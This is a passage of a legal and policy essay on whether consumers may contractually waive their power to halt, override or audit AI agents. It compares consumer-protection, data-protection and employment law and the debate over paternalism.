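This right differs from the power to halt an agent mainly because it requires three days' notice. It also wouldn't apply if Joan's agent moved her savings whenever it found a better interest rate, because those transfers don't recur at regular intervals.

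The Act also covers a situation similar to Joan's discount. A lender may not make a loan conditional on repayment by preauthorised transfers, but the official commentary on Regulation E allows a lower interest rate for borrowers who choose automatic repayment, as long as the lender also offers that type of loan without it. The borrower gets the cheaper rate and can still stop a payment. Joan's provider could do the same by charging $20 a month until she interrupts the agent and $30 a month afterwards. She could then stop the agent whenever she wanted, though she would lose future discounts by doing so.

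### Waiving a right in an emergency

American law lets borrowers waive their right to cancel certain home loans only under strict conditions. Under the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, a person who borrows against the home she lives in can usually cancel the loan until midnight of the third business day after signing. Mortgages to buy a home are exempt. The lender must generally hold back the money until the three days have passed. If she cancels, the lender loses its claim on the house and must return her fees. If the lender failed to give her the required information, the period can last up to three years.

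Congress was responding partly to home-improvement sellers who persuaded homeowners to sign contracts that put their houses at risk. The waiting period gave homeowners a few days away from the salesman to read what they had signed. But a homeowner with a collapsed roof may need the money immediately, so the regulations let her waive the waiting period for a "bona fide personal financial emergency". She must sign and date a statement that describes the emergency and specifically waives the right, and everyone else entitled to cancel must sign it too. The regulations generally prohibit printed forms for this, because lenders could otherwise include the waiver in every customer's paperwork.

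The official commentary adds that a signed waiver does not automatically protect a lender that failed to provide the right to cancel, so a lender has reason to question whether a claimed emergency is real. But the exception can be interpreted broadly. In 2020, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that an urgent need for money because of the COVID-19 pandemic could qualify.

It is hard to think of an emergency that would require Joan to give up her power to halt an agent. The ban on printed forms is easier to apply. A user who had raided her savings three times could explain in her own words why she wanted an agent that would ignore her on Friday evenings. Her statement would be better evidence of a considered choice than a ticked box. Providers would object that they can't read a million such statements. They could also have a language model draft one for each user to sign, which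 would make the requirement almost worthless.

The two rights also protect people at different times. A borrower makes one large decision and has three days to reconsider it. Joan's agent makes many small decisions over a year, and when she signs up she can't know which she will regret. A three-day cooling-off period would protect her against a persuasive sign-up screen but not against a bad order in the fourth month.

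### Discounts for leaving a right alone

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 lets consumers see the personal information a business has collected about them, have it deleted, and tell the business to stop selling it. The Act voids any contract term that purports to waive or limit these rights or the means of enforcing them. It also confirms that consumers may choose not to use their rights, but they can't bind themselves by contract to that choice.

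This law also limits indirect pressure on consumers to give up their rights, which a ban on waivers alone would not cover. A business generally may not charge consumers more because they used their rights, unless the difference is reasonably related to the value of their data to the business. It may also pay consumers for their data if they opt in and can leave at any time, and if the terms are not unjust, unreasonable, coercive or usurious.

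If the same test applied to halting, the provider could keep its $10 discount by showing that an uninterrupted month saves it about $10, but it could not justify a $5,000 exit fee. The test would be harder to apply to an agent than to data, since the provider would have to separate its savings on customer support from any commissions it earned because nobody interrupted the agent. Both make an uninterrupted agent more valuable to the provider, but users would probably object to paying more to protect its commissions.

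The right to see one's data is the nearest American parallel to auditing an agent. A log of what Joan's agent bought is probably personal information about her, so a provider covered by the Act would have to disclose it even if its terms said otherwise. But the provider would have 45 days to respond and could extend that by another 45. That may be soon enough to help her prove a mistake, but not to warn her about a transfer due on Thursday.

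### Fourteen days to withdraw

If Joan lived in Lisbon, she could withdraw from most online contracts within fourteen days without giving a reason. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 gives her this right, and under Article 25 consumers may not waive the directive's rights. Contract terms that restrict those rights "directly or indirectly" don't bind her, which should rule out a fee for withdrawing.

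She could therefore sign up for the twelve-month plan, cancel in the second week and be released from both the plan and her promise. If she had expressly asked for the agent to start immediately, she would pay for the days she had used. She could also return a washing machine within fourteen days of delivery, usually at her own expense. The right applies whether she or her agent made the mistake, so it includes the case that section 10 of the American statute does not cover.

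The directive grants the right to withdraw because a person buying at a distance can't inspect the goods first. That reason is at least as strong when an agent does the shopping, since Joan may not even have seen a photograph. But the right has many exceptions, including goods made to order and hotel rooms booked for particular dates. A consumer can also lose the right by consent, for example by agreeing to have a film supplied immediately and acknowledging that she will no longer be able to withdraw. So consumers can lose even a right they "may not waive" when keeping it would let them enjoy something and then return it.

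Consumers also need a way to use their right to withdraw. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, points out that EU consumer law is written for people clicking through a screen. Traders must now provide an online withdrawal function, typically a button, but an agent that exchanges messages directly with a shop's software never encounters one. Busch raises the possibility of requiring an equivalent that software can use, a "withdrawal API". The law also requires consumers to explicitly acknowledge an obligation to pay, and it is unclear whether an agent can do this for its user. If it can't, some orders that agents place might not bind their users.

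### Terms that a court can strike out

After fourteen days, Joan would have to rely on the EU's rules about unfair terms. Under Article 3 of the 1993 *Unfair Contract Terms Directive (UCTD)*, a term that was not individually negotiated is unfair if, "contrary to the requirement of good faith", it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. Unfair terms don't bind the consumer. Choosing between a $20 plan and a $30 plan would hardly count as negotiation, because the provider wrote the terms of both in advance.

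The provider has a good answer, because courts may not use this test to review a contract's price or main subject matter if the terms are in plain language. The provider could call its product the "uninterrupted plan" and argue that the promise is what Joan bought. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Kásler* (2014) that the exception covers only terms that set out a contract's essential obligations, so Joan could reply that the essential obligation is to run her household errands and that the promise is an extra. A court could accept either view, so the provider might escape review by advertising the waiver prominently.

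The directive's annex lists terms that may be unfair, and several resemble the indirect ways of weakening a user's power to override or halt an agent. These terms require disproportionate compensation from a consumer who breaks the contract, let only the business end the contract at will, or limit the evidence a consumer can use. A court following this list would look closely at a large exit fee or a clause that hid the agent's log. But it would have to judge each contract separately, and few users would sue over $40.

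In *Ibercaja Banco* (2020), a case about a Spanish mortgage, the Court of Justice held that a borrower could give up this protection for a particular term by agreeing not to challenge it, if her consent was free and informed. She could not give up her right to bring claims about future disputes. American law on electronic payments similarly allows consumers to waive their rights only when settling a dispute.

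The difference is what the consumer knows. In May, Joan knows that her agent overpaid by $90 in April and can decide whether to drop the matter for a $50 refund. In January, she would be giving up her objections to orders the agent hasn't placed yet. A law on AI agents could make the same distinction, letting users settle complaints about past orders but voiding promises not to interrupt future ones. This wouldn't help a user who wants to bind herself, because she wants to commit before she knows what the agent will do.

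### Consent that has to stay revocable

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people withdraw their consent to the use of their personal data at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting was. Consent doesn't count as freely given if a person can't withdraw it "without detriment", so an irrevocable consent would be invalid from the start.

A lawmaker could treat an agent's authority the same way, so that a provider that made revocation difficult would lose its permission to act for the user. That would give providers a stronger reason to comply than a rule that only struck out the offending clause. But a company can avoid the GDPR rule by relying on a legal ground other than consent. It can use data that is necessary to perform a contract, and an agent can't pay Joan's bills without reading them. To stop that use of her data, she would have to end the contract,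 which she promised not to do.

Article 22 of the GDPR lets people accept an automated decision without losing all control over it. Companies generally may not make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person by automated means alone. They can if the decision is necessary for a contract or the person explicitly consents. Even then, she keeps the right to have a human at the company intervene, to give her view and to contest the decision.

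A rule for AI agents could follow this pattern by letting a user approve a year of automatic purchases while preserving her right to contest any one of them. But Article 22 is meant for cases where a company decides something about a person, such as when a bank's software rejects a loan application. Joan's agent decides things for her, and she is the human who wants to intervene. A right to have an employee review Thursday's transfer would also do little good if the review happened on Friday.

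### Rules written for digital assistants

The European Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and scholars that proposes legislation, has written rules for software that makes contracts for consumers. Its members adopted them on 15 April 2025, according to the Institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). The 25 articles cover the consumer's contract with the software's supplier and the contracts that the software helps her make with shops. They have no legal force unless a legislature enacts them.

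The project's early plans covered most of the control powers. In *Algorithmic Contracts ADM Readiness Consumer Law* (2023), slides by one of the reporters who drafted the rules, the consumer keeps "ultimate control" by setting the assistant's parameters, objecting to contracts, and suspending or disconnecting it. The slides also propose that consumers should be unable to waive the right to use a digital assistant. This would protect the choice to delegate, for example if a shop's terms banned customers from using software to buy for them. Someone who wants users to keep control of their agents could support both protections, because a ban on using an agent also takes a choice away from the user.

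Article 6 of the adopted rules covers control before a contract is made. The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises it as requiring suppliers to use a confirmation model or an objection model, or to let consumers "opt out entirely". Under a confirmation model, the assistant would buy the washing machine only after Joan approved, while under an objection model it would announce the order and go ahead unless she objected in time. The objection model still lets her stop a purchase, and it suits an AI agent better because an agent that needed approval for every purchase would save her little effort.

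The summary's last phrase could mean that a consumer may refuse automated contracting, or that she may waive the checks. On the second reading, the rules would let her give up the chance to cancel an order. Either way, Article 6 applies to individual contracts before they are made. Joan would need a separate power to stop an agent that was sending 5,000 messages, since the messages need not be contracts.

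Article 22 of the model rules limits when a consumer is bound by what her assistant did. If the assistant departs from reasonable expectations, its action may not count as hers. This is close to the opposite of Wells Fargo's Section 15, which treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own. Article 22 would protect Joan even if she was asleep and could not stop the agent. But a shop that had acted in good faith would bear the loss unless it could recover it from the supplier.

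At the webinar, Sophia Tang of Wuhan University asked whether this was fair to traders and whether the burden on suppliers might discourage innovation. She also doubted the Institute's claim that the rules treat assistants as tools, because the rules share many features with agency law. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, praised the legal certainty the rules would bring but thought some obligations might be too rigid. Their criticisms are more about the burdens the rules impose than about whether consumers should keep control.

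The European Law Institute is now working with UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, on contract terms that companies could adopt without waiting for legislation. The project is due to end in March 2027 and is meant to cover consumer contracts as well as business ones (European Law Institute, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*). Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have drafted the business terms in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, but the Institute has not yet approved them. Under the draft, a business is normally bound by what its system does, but the parties can choose among four exceptions for an "unexpected outcome", such as an order for eleven washing machines instead of one.

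| Option | Is the business bound by the unexpected order? | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | Nothing further |
| B | Yes, unless the other side agrees to release it | Object promptly, so that both sides can review the order |
| C | No, unless it decides to accept the order | Give prompt notice of its choice |
| D | No, but it becomes bound if it fails to object promptly | Give prompt notice |

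The parties can also leave out all four options. UNCITRAL's 2024 model law, on which the draft is based, upholds any procedure the parties agree on for deciding whose act an automated action was. If they haven't agreed on one, the action is attributed to whoever used the system, even if the result was unexpected. Businesses therefore get default rules where the Institute would give consumers protection. The draft has no term on halting a system, perhaps because it governs dealings between trading parties, and a business would normally get a stop button from its own supplier.

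### When consent could not be withdrawn

American courts have also enforced a bargain much like Joan's promise. Alberto Reyes's car lease included his consent to automated and prerecorded calls from the finance company, Lincoln Automotive Financial Services. He fell behind on his payments, and the company began calling. Reyes said he wrote to ask it to stop. The company denied receiving his request, and the calls continued. He sued under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which prohibits many such calls without the recipient's consent.

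In *Reyes v. Lincoln Automotive Financial Services* (2017), a federal appeals court in New York accepted that a jury could believe Reyes had sent the letter, but ruled against him because the letter could not have withdrawn his consent. The Act doesn't define consent, so the court assumed that Congress meant the word in its ordinary legal sense. Someone who consents without getting anything in return, as when she lets a neighbour cross her garden, can usually withdraw that consent. But Reyes had consented as part of a bargain, and under contract law one party can't cancel a term without the other's agreement.

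Earlier decisions had let consumers withdraw consent to calls, but the court said those consumers had given consent without getting anything in return, for example by writing a telephone number on a credit application. Reyes also argued that the clause was not essential to a car lease. The court replied that people must keep minor promises too. It recognised that businesses might put such clauses in every contract and weaken the Act, but considered that a problem for Congress to solve.

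Joan's provider could use this reasoning. She took $10 a month for her promise, so it was part of a bargain, and a court that followed *Reyes* might hold that she could not withdraw it. The decision goes further than the ordinary agency rule because Reyes could not withdraw his consent even by paying damages.

There are two reasons to doubt that the Reyes decision would extend to Joan. The finance company was calling Reyes on its own behalf, so the rule that a principal can always dismiss an agent did not apply. His consent also exposed him to unwanted calls, whereas Joan's would let software keep spending her money. On the other hand, a company can stop calling someone much more easily than it can stop a year of half-finished errands, and the court still held Reyes to his promise.

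Other courts have disagreed about whether to follow the decision. A federal appeals court in Atlanta followed it in *Medley v. Dish Network* (2020), in which a satellite television customer had tried to withdraw consent that was part of her contract. A federal trial court in Tennessee refused to follow it in *Ammons v. Ally Financial* (2018). Also in 2018, in *ACA International v. FCC*, an appeals court in Washington upheld a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruling that people may revoke consent by any reasonable means. The court noted that the ruling stopped callers from imposing their own revocation procedure but did not address procedures both sides had agreed to by contract.

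In 2024, the FCC added the right to revoke consent by any reasonable means to its regulations. Callers may not require a single method and must stop within ten business days. The regulations make no exception for consent given in a contract, which helps people in Reyes's position. But the US Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) that trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the Act, so a court could still adopt the reasoning in *Reyes*.

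The FCC has since reopened the question of how people may revoke consent. R.E.A.C.H., a trade group for marketers and lead generators, blames the current rules for a "wave of frivolous litigation" in *Comments of R.E.A.C.H* (2026). Its members would benefit from tighter limits on revocation, but companies do face a practical difficulty when they must recognise a withdrawal however a customer words it. A provider whose agent takes typed instructions would face the same difficulty if a user wrote "leave it for now" and later said she had meant "stop".

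*Reyes* differs from the law on recurring payments largely because Congress wrote the two statutes differently. Congress gave consumers a right to stop recurring payments and expressly barred them from waiving it. For automated calls, Congress required consent but did not say whether a person could promise never to withdraw it, so two appeals courts applied ordinary contract law. If a legislature gave users a right to halt their agents without mentioning waivers, a provider could likewise argue that contract law binds users to a promise not to interrupt them.

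## What does employment law show about rights that cannot be waived?

In the United States, no contract can take away a worker's power to quit, even if he has promised to stay. Two Supreme Court cases explain why. In each, a poor labourer had left a job while owing his employer a few dollars.

### The right to quit

In December 1907, a man named Bailey agreed to work for the Riverside Company in Alabama for a year at $12 a month. The company advanced him $15 and planned to recover it by deducting $1.25 a month from his wages. Bailey left after about five weeks without repaying the advance. Under Alabama law, leaving without just cause and without repaying was enough evidence for a jury to find that he had meant to defraud the company. The state's courts did not let him testify about his unspoken intentions. The jury convicted him, and he faced a $30 fine plus costs, or 136 days of hard labour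 if he didn't pay.

In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the US Supreme Court struck down the rule of evidence used to convict Bailey, a worker who had broken his labor contract. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude except as a punishment for crime, and an 1867 statute bans peonage, which is compulsory work to pay off a debt. Signing the contract did not remove Bailey's protection, because forced work would be "not less involuntary because of the original agreement". A worker who breaks his contract is liable for the loss he causes, "but not to enforced labor".

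Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented. He wrote that the state should prohibit a contract that ought not to be made, but that if a contract is fair, the state is entitled to "throw its weight on the side of performance". A provider could make the same argument about Joan's twelve-month promise. The majority thought that the state may enforce some contracts only with money, even if they are perfectly fair.

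Florida kept passing similar laws. In January 1943 the authorities arrested Pollock, an illiterate labourer who had taken a $5 advance and not worked it off. He pleaded guilty without a lawyer and went to jail because he couldn't pay a $100 fine. In *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), the US Supreme Court struck down the law and explained the right to quit more fully. It said a worker's general defence against bad pay, hours or treatment "is the right to change employers". If he can't leave, he has no power to improve his conditions and his employer has no incentive to do so. Conditions then get worse for everyone who competes with him for work. A state therefore may not compel servitude "even if it was voluntarily contracted for".

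Both cases concerned criminal penalties, but a civil court order sending a worker back to his job raises much the same problem. Courts can jail people who disobey their orders, so he would again work under threat of prison. *Pollock* quotes the historian Albert Bushnell Hart, who thought nobody was wise enough to find a way to make people perform a labour contract without "the principle of bondage". A judge would also struggle to tell whether a reluctant worker was doing his best. Damages avoid both problems, since the employer can hire a replacement and sue for the extra cost.

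The worker therefore has the power to leave but may have to pay damages for using it, which is roughly the position of a principal who dismisses an agent early under agency law. Neither decision limits those damages, and a contract that required Bailey to pay $1,000 for leaving would have kept him in the job almost as effectively as the threat of jail.

### The night watchman's cheque

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 requires American employers to pay a minimum wage and overtime. Like the statute in *Reyes*, it didn't mention waivers. An early version of the bill would have voided them, but Congress dropped that clause before passing the bill. The court in *Reyes* took the statute's silence to leave the consumer bound by his contract, but the US Supreme Court held in *Brooklyn Savings Bank v. O'Neil* (1945) that a worker's waiver didn't bind him.

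O'Neil worked as a night watchman in an office building owned by the bank from 1938 to 1940, and the bank paid him no overtime. More than two years after he left, it calculated what it owed and offered him a cheque for $423.16 if he released all his rights under the Act. He signed the release and took the cheque. But the Act also entitled underpaid workers to an additional sum equal to their unpaid wages, as compensation for the delay, and O'Neil sued for it.

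The majority held that the release didn't bar his claim, because he and the bank had no genuine dispute about what the bank owed him. A person can't waive a private right that a law grants in the public interest if the waiver would defeat the law's purpose. Congress had wanted to protect national health and trade from very low wages and very long hours. It acted because some workers lacked the bargaining power to get a subsistence wage, and the court thought they would be no better at bargaining over a release.

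The court also considered how the Act worked in practice. At the time, only workers could sue for unpaid wages, so enforcement depended partly on their claims. An employer that could buy cheap releases might underpay a hundred watchmen, wait to see who complained, and lose little if a few did. The court also thought an employer should not gain "a competitive advantage" because its workers were more willing to waive their claims than a rival's. If one landlord could get releases from its watchmen and charge lower rents, others would be under pressure to do the same.

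Chief Justice Harlan Stone and two colleagues dissented. They accepted that workers couldn't release the wages themselves, but regarded the extra payment as an ordinary private claim. Stone objected to placing the employee "so far in tutelage" that he could not give it up. In a companion case, a box-factory worker had accepted $500 when he and his employer both knew he was owed more, and all the justices agreed that this release was void. They disagreed only about how much beyond the basic wage the law should protect. Lawmakers who protected a user's power to halt an agent would also have to decide whether to protect the user's right to compensation when the stop button fails.

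### Three waivers that the law allows

Legislatures let workers waive some other rights under certain conditions. An American employer that dismisses an older worker often offers severance pay in return for a promise not to sue for age discrimination. British employers settle many kinds of claims in a similar way. British workers can also opt out of the 48-hour limit on their working week, which is normally averaged over 17 weeks.

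| | US age-discrimination waiver | UK settlement agreement | UK 48-hour opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the worker gives up | Claims that exist when she signs | The particular claims that the agreement covers | The limit on her future hours |
| Form | Understandable wording that refers specifically to rights under the Act | Written; names the adviser and states that it meets the legal conditions | Written and voluntary |
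| Advice | Employer must advise her in writing to consult a lawyer | She must actually receive independent advice | None required |
| Time to consider | At least 21 days, or 45 in a group programme | No minimum in the section | No minimum |
| Changing her mind | 7 days after signing | No such right in the section | At any time, on 7 days' written notice unless the agreement sets another period, which can't exceed three months |

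The American conditions, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Waiver of rights or claims*, also require the employer to offer something beyond what it already owes, so a worker's final pay cheque can't count as payment for giving up her claim. According to FindLaw's *EEOC Issues Final Regulations Governing Waivers Of Rights And Claims Under ADEA*, her time to consider runs from the employer's final offer, so the employer can't use up most of it on an early draft. In a group redundancy, the employer must also list the job titles and ages of the people it selected and of comparable colleagues it kept, as a federal notice on govinfo explains. The worker can then see whether the employer mostly chose older people before she gives up her right to complain.

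The Supreme Court ruled in 1998 that a worker who signed a release that didn't meet the conditions could keep the severance pay and still sue. FindLaw's *EEOC Clarifies Rules On Age Discrimination Waivers* reports that some employers then switched from waivers to "covenants not to sue". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Waivers of rights and claims* (2003) extends the rule about keeping the money to those covenants and to any "equivalent arrangement", which makes the rule harder to avoid by using a different type of clause.

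Britain relies more on advice. Section 203 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* voids any term that limits the Act or stops a worker from bringing a claim under it to an employment tribunal. The main exceptions are settlements reached through an official conciliator and agreements made after an independent adviser has explained what the worker is giving up. The adviser can be a lawyer, or someone whom a trade union or advice centre has certified as competent. The adviser can't work for the employer, and an advice centre can't charge the worker. Insurance or a professional indemnity must cover the risk that the advice causes the worker a loss. In *Hinton v University of East London*, the Court of Appeal held that a general phrase about settling all claims did not identify the claims precisely enough.

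Neither of these models would support Joan's promise. Both let a worker give up a complaint about something that has already happened, as consumer law does when it lets people settle disputes. Only the 48-hour opt-out applies to the future, and the worker can end it at any time by giving notice.

### What happened to the 48-hour week

The *Working Time Regulations 1998* let a worker opt out of the 48-hour weekly maximum indefinitely but preserve her right to end the opt-out. The UK government's guidance, *Maximum weekly working hours*, says she can end it "even if it's part of your employment contract". An employer may not dismiss her or treat her unfairly for refusing to opt out. *The 48-hour weekly maximum*, guidance from Britain's workplace advice service, Acas, lists being passed over for promotion as an example of unfair treatment. Some workers can't opt out at all, including airline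 staff and most delivery drivers, who could injure other people if they were tired.

Employers have collected far more opt-outs than they need to cover staff who work long hours. BIS's *The Impact of the Working Time Regulations on the UK labour market* (2014), a review by the government's business department, found that 32 per cent of British workplaces had at least one worker who had opted out, and that in 15 per cent every worker had. Larger employers tended to ask staff to sign "just in case".

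Barnard, Deakin and Hobbs (2004), in *Opting Out of the 48-Hour Week*, studied 13 employers and found one reason employers used opt-outs even for staff who didn't work long hours. They didn't have to record the hours of people who had opted out, so the waiver saved paperwork. At a manufacturer of aluminium castings with 420 staff, everyone had opted out of the 48-hour limit, although only five or six people regularly exceeded it. The sample was too small to represent British employers generally, but this case shows how a waiver designed for a few willing workers can become a standard form.

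BIS nevertheless thought that most people working long hours did so by choice. In 2013, only 13 per cent of employees who worked more than 48 hours wanted to cut their week to 48 or less if it meant less pay. But in a small 2004 survey, 21 per cent of those who had signed an opt-out felt some compulsion from their employer. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, says employers appear able to make opting out a condition of getting the job. A new recruit may well sign because everybody does, and never think about it again because she works 38 hours a week. The right to withdraw matters most to the minority who would use it, and they need to know they have it.

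Seven days' notice works for a limit on average hours, but it would be too slow for halting an agent.

### Escaping control and exercising it

A worker who quits escapes someone else's control over his time and body, whereas Joan wants to keep control over a piece of software. If Alabama had held Bailey to his contract, he would have had to work almost eleven more months for the Riverside Company. Joan could still spend each day as she liked if a court enforced her contract, though she might have less money.

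Joan's position is closer to the Riverside Company's than to Bailey's, because she gives the instructions. In employment law, the closest equivalent to revoking an agent's authority is dismissing an employee. British law restricts dismissal to protect people who depend on their jobs. A shopping agent doesn't depend on its job, so that reason for limiting Joan's power doesn't apply. But neither does the main reason for making Bailey's power to quit inalienable, which was to prevent forced labour. Calling the power to halt an agent "a right to quit" gives it moral force that belongs to cases about forced labour.

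*Pollock*'s point about incentives applies better. A provider that can't lose Joan as a customer until next January has less reason to fix a fault in April. But it still needs new customers, and it will want her to renew. People accept twelve-month phone contracts on much the same terms. The argument therefore supports limiting how long promises can last more than banning them all.

### Who bargains, and who gets undercut

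O'Neil had already done the work and had waited years for his money, whereas Joan is choosing between a $20 plan and a $30 plan for a service she could do without. She is still at a real disadvantage when she signs up, because she can't negotiate the wording and knows much less than the provider about how often its agent goes wrong. But she can go elsewhere as long as somebody sells an agent without the promise. If every provider adopted the same clause, she would have to accept it or manage without an agent. American banks' restrictions on agents spread within weeks, so similar terms could become common quickly.

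She would be much more like O'Neil after a loss. If the agent had wrongly moved her $4,000 and her rent was due, she might accept the provider's offer of an immediate $240 to release every claim, for the same reason that he took his cheque. Even by analogy, *O'Neil* would not decide her case if she and the provider honestly disagreed about who was at fault, because the court left open whether a release could settle a genuine dispute.

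Undercutting could also happen among providers. If two firms both charge $30 and let users interrupt their agents, one could start requiring the twelve-month promise and drop its price to $20. Shoppers compare prices more readily than they compare stop buttons. The other firm may therefore lose customers who would have paid for the button had they thought about it, so its safest response is to copy the clause.

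But firms undercut each other all the time, and customers usually benefit. In *O'Neil*, Congress had already decided that nobody should work for less than a certain wage, and the court was preventing waivers from undermining that minimum. The argument explains why a minimum needs protection once it exists, but it can't show that users' control over agents deserves one. A national minimum also doesn't bind foreign competitors. Barnard and colleagues interviewed an employers' group, which relayed an appliance manufacturer's complaint that a strict 48-hour limit would make its products less competitive abroad.

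### Households, businesses and employees

These two reasons are stronger for some users than for others. Unequal bargaining power matters most for households, which accept the provider's terms without negotiating. A large company can negotiate its own stop procedure and pay a lawyer to read the contract. Many small businesses can't, and a florist may have no more influence over an AI provider than Joan does. Employment law generally doesn't protect small business owners. The UK's working-time rules, for example, don't cover the self-employed.

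Undercutting matters most for businesses. Joan's promise doesn't lower anybody else's income, but a travel agency that lets its AI agent run for a year without interruption can charge less than a careful rival, because it saves the cost of staff to watch the agent. If travellers bear most of the harm from the agent's mistakes, the careful rival loses business for protecting them. This resembles the competition between employers that concerned the court in *O'Neil*, and it would happen even if both agencies had excellent lawyers.

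An employee who must work through her employer's agent is in a different position. Suppose Joan works for that travel agency, and her employment contract forbids her to override the agent that answers customers in her name. She hasn't waived a power of her own, because the agency is the principal and can decide who may halt the agent, just as it decides who may sign cheques. It also has a sensible reason to be strict, since one annoyed clerk could otherwise stop the bookings of thousands of customers.

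Employment law protects her directly here, rather than by analogy. In Britain, the agency can't let the software put her on a 55-hour rota all year unless she has opted out in writing or falls under another exception. In the United States, she can't sign away her overtime because the software logged fewer hours than she worked. She may need the log to prove the difference, so auditing is probably the power over the software that matters most to her, and she needs it against her own employer. She can always quit, but she would lose her income to stop a rude message. If the agency disciplines her for a message she wasn't allowed to stop, protection from blame would help her more directly than a right to halt the whole system.

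## Is it paternalistic to refuse to enforce a waiver?

Most laws against waivers protect people who had little choice or didn't know what they were signing. Joan might be in neither position. Suppose she has read the whole twelve-month promise, puts the chance of a serious mistake at 1 in 100, could afford to lose $4,000, and wants the $10 a month anyway. A law that voids her promise would overrule a competent adult's decision about her own money.

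Joan can already do far more reckless things with the $4,000, such as losing it all in a casino in one weekend or lending it to a cousin who has never repaid anyone. Lawmakers who allow that have to explain why she may not accept $120 to give up her power to override or halt an agent. They may know how often agents go wrong on average, but she knows that she checked on her last agent twice in a year and changed nothing either time.

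The charge of paternalism is even stronger when a user has raided her savings three times and wants an agent that will ignore her if she asks for the money on a Friday evening. She cares more about giving up the power to override the agent than about the discount. Lawmakers who refuse to enforce her waiver favor what she wants on Friday evening over what she wanted when she made the plan.

### Hard and soft paternalism

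The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry treats an act as paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, and only because the person interfering thinks it will do her good. A legislature that voided waivers to spare strangers a flood of messages would therefore not be acting paternalistically. A law meant to protect Joan could still be paternalistic, even if it fined only the provider. The entry gives the example of a state that stops a company from making cigarettes in order to protect smokers who accept the risk, and calls this "impure" paternalism.

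Philosophers usually distinguish soft from hard paternalism with an example from Mill. A man is about to walk across a damaged bridge, and nobody nearby speaks his language. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and let him cross if he does. A hard paternalist thinks it may be right to stop him even if he knows.

Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, defended the soft view in *Harm to Self* (1986). *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains that, on his account, the state always has a good reason to prevent people from harming themselves by conduct that is less than substantially voluntary. If the conduct is voluntary, the harm they do to themselves is never a good reason for a criminal prohibition. Feinberg was writing about criminal law, and voiding a clause is much milder than jailing someone, so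 a person could agree with him about crimes and still accept some hard paternalism in contracts.

If Joan clicked through the sign-up screen at midnight, a soft paternalist may step in to ask whether she knows what she is giving up. If she sincerely says yes, he has to let her sign. Soft paternalism therefore supports checking her consent much more easily than it supports banning the waiver.

A ban is also easier to defend if lawmakers are correcting Joan's methods rather than her aims. If she mainly wants to keep her savings safe, and the promise puts them at risk, a ban would help her get what she wants. But if she cares more about an easy life than about $4,000, a ban replaces her priorities with someone else's.

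The legal theorist Duncan Kennedy accepted that in 1982. He argued that paternalism explains many compulsory contract terms better than unequal bargaining power does, and he denied that the protected person must be incapable in some way. He based paternalism on "empathy or love". That is a fairly good account of why a sister would hide Joan's credit card. It is less convincing for a legislature, which doesn't know Joan and has to write one rule for a million users, only some of whom are like her.

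### Regret in the fourth month

In *Paternalism and the Law of Contracts* (1983), Anthony Kronman looked for a better reason for contract law to limit people's power to bind themselves. His argument, as Matsumura describes it in *Binding Future Selves* (2014), depends on a distinction between disappointment and regret.

If the agent turns out to be clumsier than Joan expected, she is disappointed, but she can still see why she signed. Regret, in Kronman's sense, comes from a change in her goals, and his example is a religious conversion. Suppose Joan becomes a Muslim in March and now believes that earning interest is wrong, while her agent keeps moving her savings to wherever the interest is highest. Everything she believed about the agent in January was true, but the promise now looks pointless to her, or worse. Kronman thought that having to act on abandoned goals could demoralise a person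 enough to destroy her confidence in her ability to make lasting commitments.

He applied this mainly to court orders that force someone to perform personal services, which he considered a form of self-enslavement. He had no such objection to damages. Joan performs no services under her promise, so the argument is weaker for her than for a singer whom a court orders to perform. It still has some force, because the agent acts in her name every week. At most it supports the existing rule in agency law, that she can dismiss the agent but has to pay for doing so.

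Matsumura doubts that a change of goals should count even that much. In *A.Z. v. B.Z.* (2000), a husband and wife had signed a clinic's form that gave her their frozen embryos if they separated. The highest court in Massachusetts found no binding agreement between them, and said it would not have enforced even a clear one that made someone a parent against his will. Matsumura objects that the husband's earlier and later choices were both about becoming a parent, so the importance of the subject can't show which choice a court should respect. He adds that judges who favour the later choice have given no reason for it.

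Joan's case has the same gap as that of Parfit's young nobleman. *Specific Performance* favors letting parties bind themselves more firmly than the common law now does, but it still describes the conflict between a person's present plans and her future self's freedom as perhaps the hardest question for a liberal theory of contract.

We have reasons to favour Joan's choice in April over her choice in January even if she hasn't become a different person. By April she has seen three months of the agent's work, and she will bear the consequences of its next mistake. But these reasons carry little weight in the case of the user with the savings plan, who signed because they expected to change their mind.

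### A court with reasons of its own

Critics often call the unconscionability doctrine, which lets a court refuse to enforce a grossly unfair contract, paternalistic. Seana Shiffrin's *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000) gives a different answer to this charge. Roughly, by her definition (quoted in Spector's *A Contractarian Approach to Unconscionability*, 2006), one person treats another paternalistically if she substitutes her own judgment for the other's, on a matter that is the other's to decide, because she considers her own judgment at least as likely to be the better one.

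Whether it is paternalistic for a judge to refuse to enforce a contract depends on the judge's motive. The judge may be acting from what Shiffrin calls "a self-regarding concern not to facilitate or assist" exploitation, rather than from a belief that he knows better than the parties. Shiffrin compares this to someone who won't buy cigarettes for a friend. He may refuse because he doesn't want to contribute to her illness, not because he thinks he is entitled to run her life. That can be his reason even if he expects her to get the cigarettes elsewhere.

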